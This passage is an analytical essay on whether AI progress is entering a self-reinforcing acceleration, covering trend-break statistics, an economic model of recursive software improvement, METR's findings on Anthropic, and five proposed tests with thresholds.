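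This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities a model already has, but it is weaker evidence that general ability will jump. A study of a seven-billion-parameter language model, also from 2025, found that different groups of training data reached the grokking stage at different times. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly but at different times, an index that averages them will rise smoothly.

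The exception would be a skill that many others depend on. For instance, a model that suddenly became able to learn from experience on the job might improve at hundreds of kinds of work within months. None of the grokking experiments shows a skill that broad.

### Testing a trend for a break

A claim that progress has sped up for good concerns the slope of a trend. To test it, an analyst first fits one straight line to the scores and then fits two lines that meet at a date t*:

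score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*)

The score grows by b points a year before t* and by b + c afterwards. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That makes b about 8 and c about 7.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because c can be zero. The analyst therefore has to check how often random scatter alone would improve the fit as much as the second line did. Searching for the best date makes a false break more likely, since almost any irregular series bends somewhere. One remedy is to simulate 1,000 series with the same scatter but no break, then search each in the same way. If only ten show an equally large improvement, chance is a poor explanation.

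Scores published after a break was first estimated test it more strictly, because the original line wasn't fitted to them. The 2024 break has passed this test, since Epoch's later estimate, which includes the models of summer 2026, is still 14 points a year.

The rate of progress has already nearly doubled once, but it then stayed roughly constant for two years. If AI's help with research had been the main cause of the increase and had kept growing, the rate should have kept rising.

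If METR's estimate is right that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, that would be a second break. This is hard to confirm, partly because a single jump looks much like a faster trend at first. Suppose the usual rate is 14 points a year and one unusually large model adds 5 points at once. After six months, the total gain is 12 points, compared with 14 if the rate had doubled instead. After 18 months, the gain is 26 points, compared with 42, and the two cases are easy to tell apart.

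Combining companies' figures can also create a break in the growth trend that no single company experienced. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up mostly because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of the total.

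The trend in the top score on a capability index can steepen for the same reason. If a company that has always improved faster than the leader overtakes it, the top score starts to rise faster, even though neither company has changed its pace. Anyone looking for a break in the trend should therefore check each developer's models separately as well as the top score.

### What caused the break?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's published policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently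 meet" this threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, though she had not seen the unredacted version of METR's report. Her reading is plausible, but METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and a policy based on the fastest earlier rate is harder to satisfy.

The cause is also uncertain. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes sceptical reactions from researchers including OpenAI's David Holtz and Google DeepMind's Seb Krier. Some objected that the redactions left too little evidence, and others said that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing faster than its models' abilities.

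METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration answers only part of the second objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. Computing for experiments could therefore have grown faster even if computing for training did not. Computing for AI assistants did grow faster at OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

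### When does growth feed itself?

When AI contributes to its own development, progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement helps the next one more than using up the easy ideas hinders it. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers without runaway growth.

A standard model of innovation makes this exact. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that S doubles when the same model needs half as much computing to train. Let L be the amount of research labour. The speed of improvement is then:

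dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate = L^λ / S^β

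With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as S rises, provided β is above zero. But if AI systems do all the research, L rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many systems on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient, which takes ten doublings. The growth rate then doubles if β is 0.5, stays the same if β is 0.6, and falls to a quarter of its initial value if β is 0.8.

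This is the closest match to a phase transition in physics. The control variable is the strength of the feedback, and its critical value is where λ equals β. Growth fades below that point and accelerates above it. Unlike liquid water and steam, the two kinds of growth look almost identical at first. In the example with β at 0.5, growth is only 7% faster after the first doubling.

The condition also shows why full automation is not enough. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't follow if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

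AGI in 2027 does not require self-feeding growth either. Suppose automation suddenly gave a company 30 times as much research labour, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8. Progress would at first be 7.7 times as fast. The growth rate would then decline, but after ten doublings it would still be nearly twice the original rate. A temporary surge of that size could be enough to reach a milestone that was already close.

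Even a loop that passes the test might not produce infinite growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any particular date. To become infinite by some date, the generation time, which is the time for one pass around the feedback loop, must shrink rapidly towards zero. If successive generations multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16 but each took six months, ability would grow 1,024-fold in two years. Growth would be accelerating, but it would never become infinite. Ord's distinction matters for forecasting dates because training runs and experiments take time.

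### Is the loop strong enough yet?

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. If software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, then λ times the growth of research effort must equal β times the growth of efficiency. The ratio λ/β, or return to research, is therefore the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

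Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly university economists, assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return exactly 1. They link research labour to software efficiency through scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rather than assuming that labour rises in proportion to efficiency.

Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double effective research. The researchers put this threshold at 15% more research effort per ECI point.

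The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Even 9% is probably too high, because staff surveys tend to overstate the effect on research as a whole.

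The single figure makes the threshold look much more certain than it is. The table keeps the tripling of research effort but uses other estimates of software progress that the researchers cite.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

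With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the same staff survey would imply that the loop is already self-sustaining. If the true productivity gain was only twofold, the actual figure would be about 4%, below every threshold in the table. The data therefore don't settle whether the loop is self-sustaining, although most combinations put the figure below the threshold.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Early coding assistants may have contributed almost nothing, in which case most of the gain came from the last few models. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

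Their threshold requires research effort to double just under every four months at 14 ECI points a year, or about every two months at Anthropic if its scores are rising twice as fast as usual. The company's informal polls suggest that staff sped up roughly twofold over a few months in 2026. That is close enough to the threshold to deserve better measurement, though such polls can't measure the company's whole research effort.

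### What METR's report changes

Cunningham and colleagues finished their paper seven weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers those findings strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

He divides the loop into three stages:

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's report |
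|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases the total research effort | Slightly stronger, but a shortage of computing could still limit it |
| More effort produces better models | A bit stronger |

The middle stage is the most uncertain. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. But it is consistent with the more moderate view that compute will eventually cap progress at several times today's speed. Davidson says the question is still open.

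He argues that even people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up can't ignore it. If research effort didn't grow much, then each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which also strengthens the loop. This doesn't hold if hiring or computing for experiments grew faster too, which is why the critics' point about Anthropic's spending matters most here.

Davidson's simple model, which Lifland and colleagues used for one of their forecasts, predicts superintelligence in around a year, but it assumes that the feedback is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. It therefore estimates how fast an explosion would be, but provides no evidence that one will happen.

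### Reasons the loop might weaken

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that λ is very low when the extra labour consists of more copies of the same model. Naam's main claim is that parallel agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. A thousand agents can test a thousand ideas, but they may all overlook the same good one. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many agents make progress ten times as fast, and if it is 0.2, only 2.5 times as fast. Naam warns that there are few experiments on this, and the answer probably varies by task.

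There is also evidence that β is high. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive even as progress has accelerated. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Some software improvements might also depend on more computing power. A new design could cut the cost of a small training run by only 10% but that of an enormous one by three-quarters. If so, past progress overstates what companies could achieve with software alone, because training runs were growing at the same time. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the loop but thinks the effect is small if companies measure software progress every few months, as he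 suspects they do. Training compute usually grows four- to fivefold a year, or only about 1.5-fold in three months, so larger scale can explain little of the progress measured over that time.

AI could also improve one part of model-building and leave another unchanged. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take 100 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 200 hours to 110, but improving it further can never cut the total below 100. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It would meet every condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stop.

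Money creates a slower loop alongside the software one. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to improve the next models. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not, but companies have to find sites and power for their data centres. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

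### A narrow acceleration

The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve the software, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, most likely in programming, mathematics and other fields where a machine can check the result.

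Such a split would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete reliably has grown slowly. Both could be right if the loop is narrow. In that case, an automated AI researcher might arrive in 2027 without AGI arriving by the definitions that require skill across most professions.

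Faster progress on a narrow set of tasks might spread to others. While trying to raise a benchmark score, human or AI researchers might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use. That would remove one of the main limits on AI's ability to do ordinary work. Nobody can infer from a rising programming score how likely such a discovery is.

### Five tests

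A useful test needs a threshold set before the result is known. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), written by a lawyer, proposes several for a different purpose. It argues that general intelligence depends on 23 separate constraints, so progress on one won't carry over to the others, and it states what results would refute this.

One result that would count as a phase transition is a single model making proportional gains, within a factor of two, on both formal reasoning and tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated space. The model must use the same weights for both, without special training for either. This is a good test of whether gains extend beyond the subjects that developers train for. However, a company could deliberately train for both, so a pass would be stronger evidence if the developer disclosed its training data.

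Bakshi would also count a correlation above 0.7 between two abilities, across at least ten families of models, as evidence that they are connected. This threshold is less informative, because with only ten families, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The general improvement of newer models would also inflate the correlation.

Bakshi's thresholds concern transfer between abilities, so they don't cover trends, time horizons or doubling times. Two more published thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's policy and the work of Cunningham and colleagues. The thresholds labelled "illustrative" are not published standards, and stricter or looser ones would also be reasonable.

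The test of doubling times may be slow. If time horizons double in 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.2, the three doublings take almost eleven months, so a count starting from METR's update in November 2026 would end in October 2027. Even then, a small decline would be weak evidence, because three random numbers fall in decreasing order one time in six. A much sharper acceleration would be visible sooner.

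| Test | Threshold | Origin of the threshold | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level scores on a new kind of test at its release | A leading model matches the median first-time human before developers can prepare for the test | Illustrative | Not met. Leading models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out |
| Gains in untrained fields | One model gains on formal reasoning and on physical or simulated tasks, within a factor of two, using the same weights and no special training | Bakshi | Not shown. METR's evidence of faster progress covers well-specified tasks |
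| A break that holds across developers and measures | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest earlier sustained rate | Anthropic's policy, as Cotra describes it | Disputed at Anthropic, where METR's estimate is 1.9 |
| | At least three developers show the break on two independent measures for a year | Illustrative | Not met. With all developers included, METR's estimate falls to 1.4 |
| Real-work horizons catching up | The gap between benchmark horizons and a company's own tasks shrinks for two half-years in a row | Illustrative | Not met. Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI is growing |
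| Shrinking doubling times without faster growth in computing or staff | Three successive doublings, each at least 10% faster than the last | Illustrative | Too early to tell |
| | Each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort | Cunningham and colleagues | Probably not met. Their rough estimate is 9%, from before METR's report |
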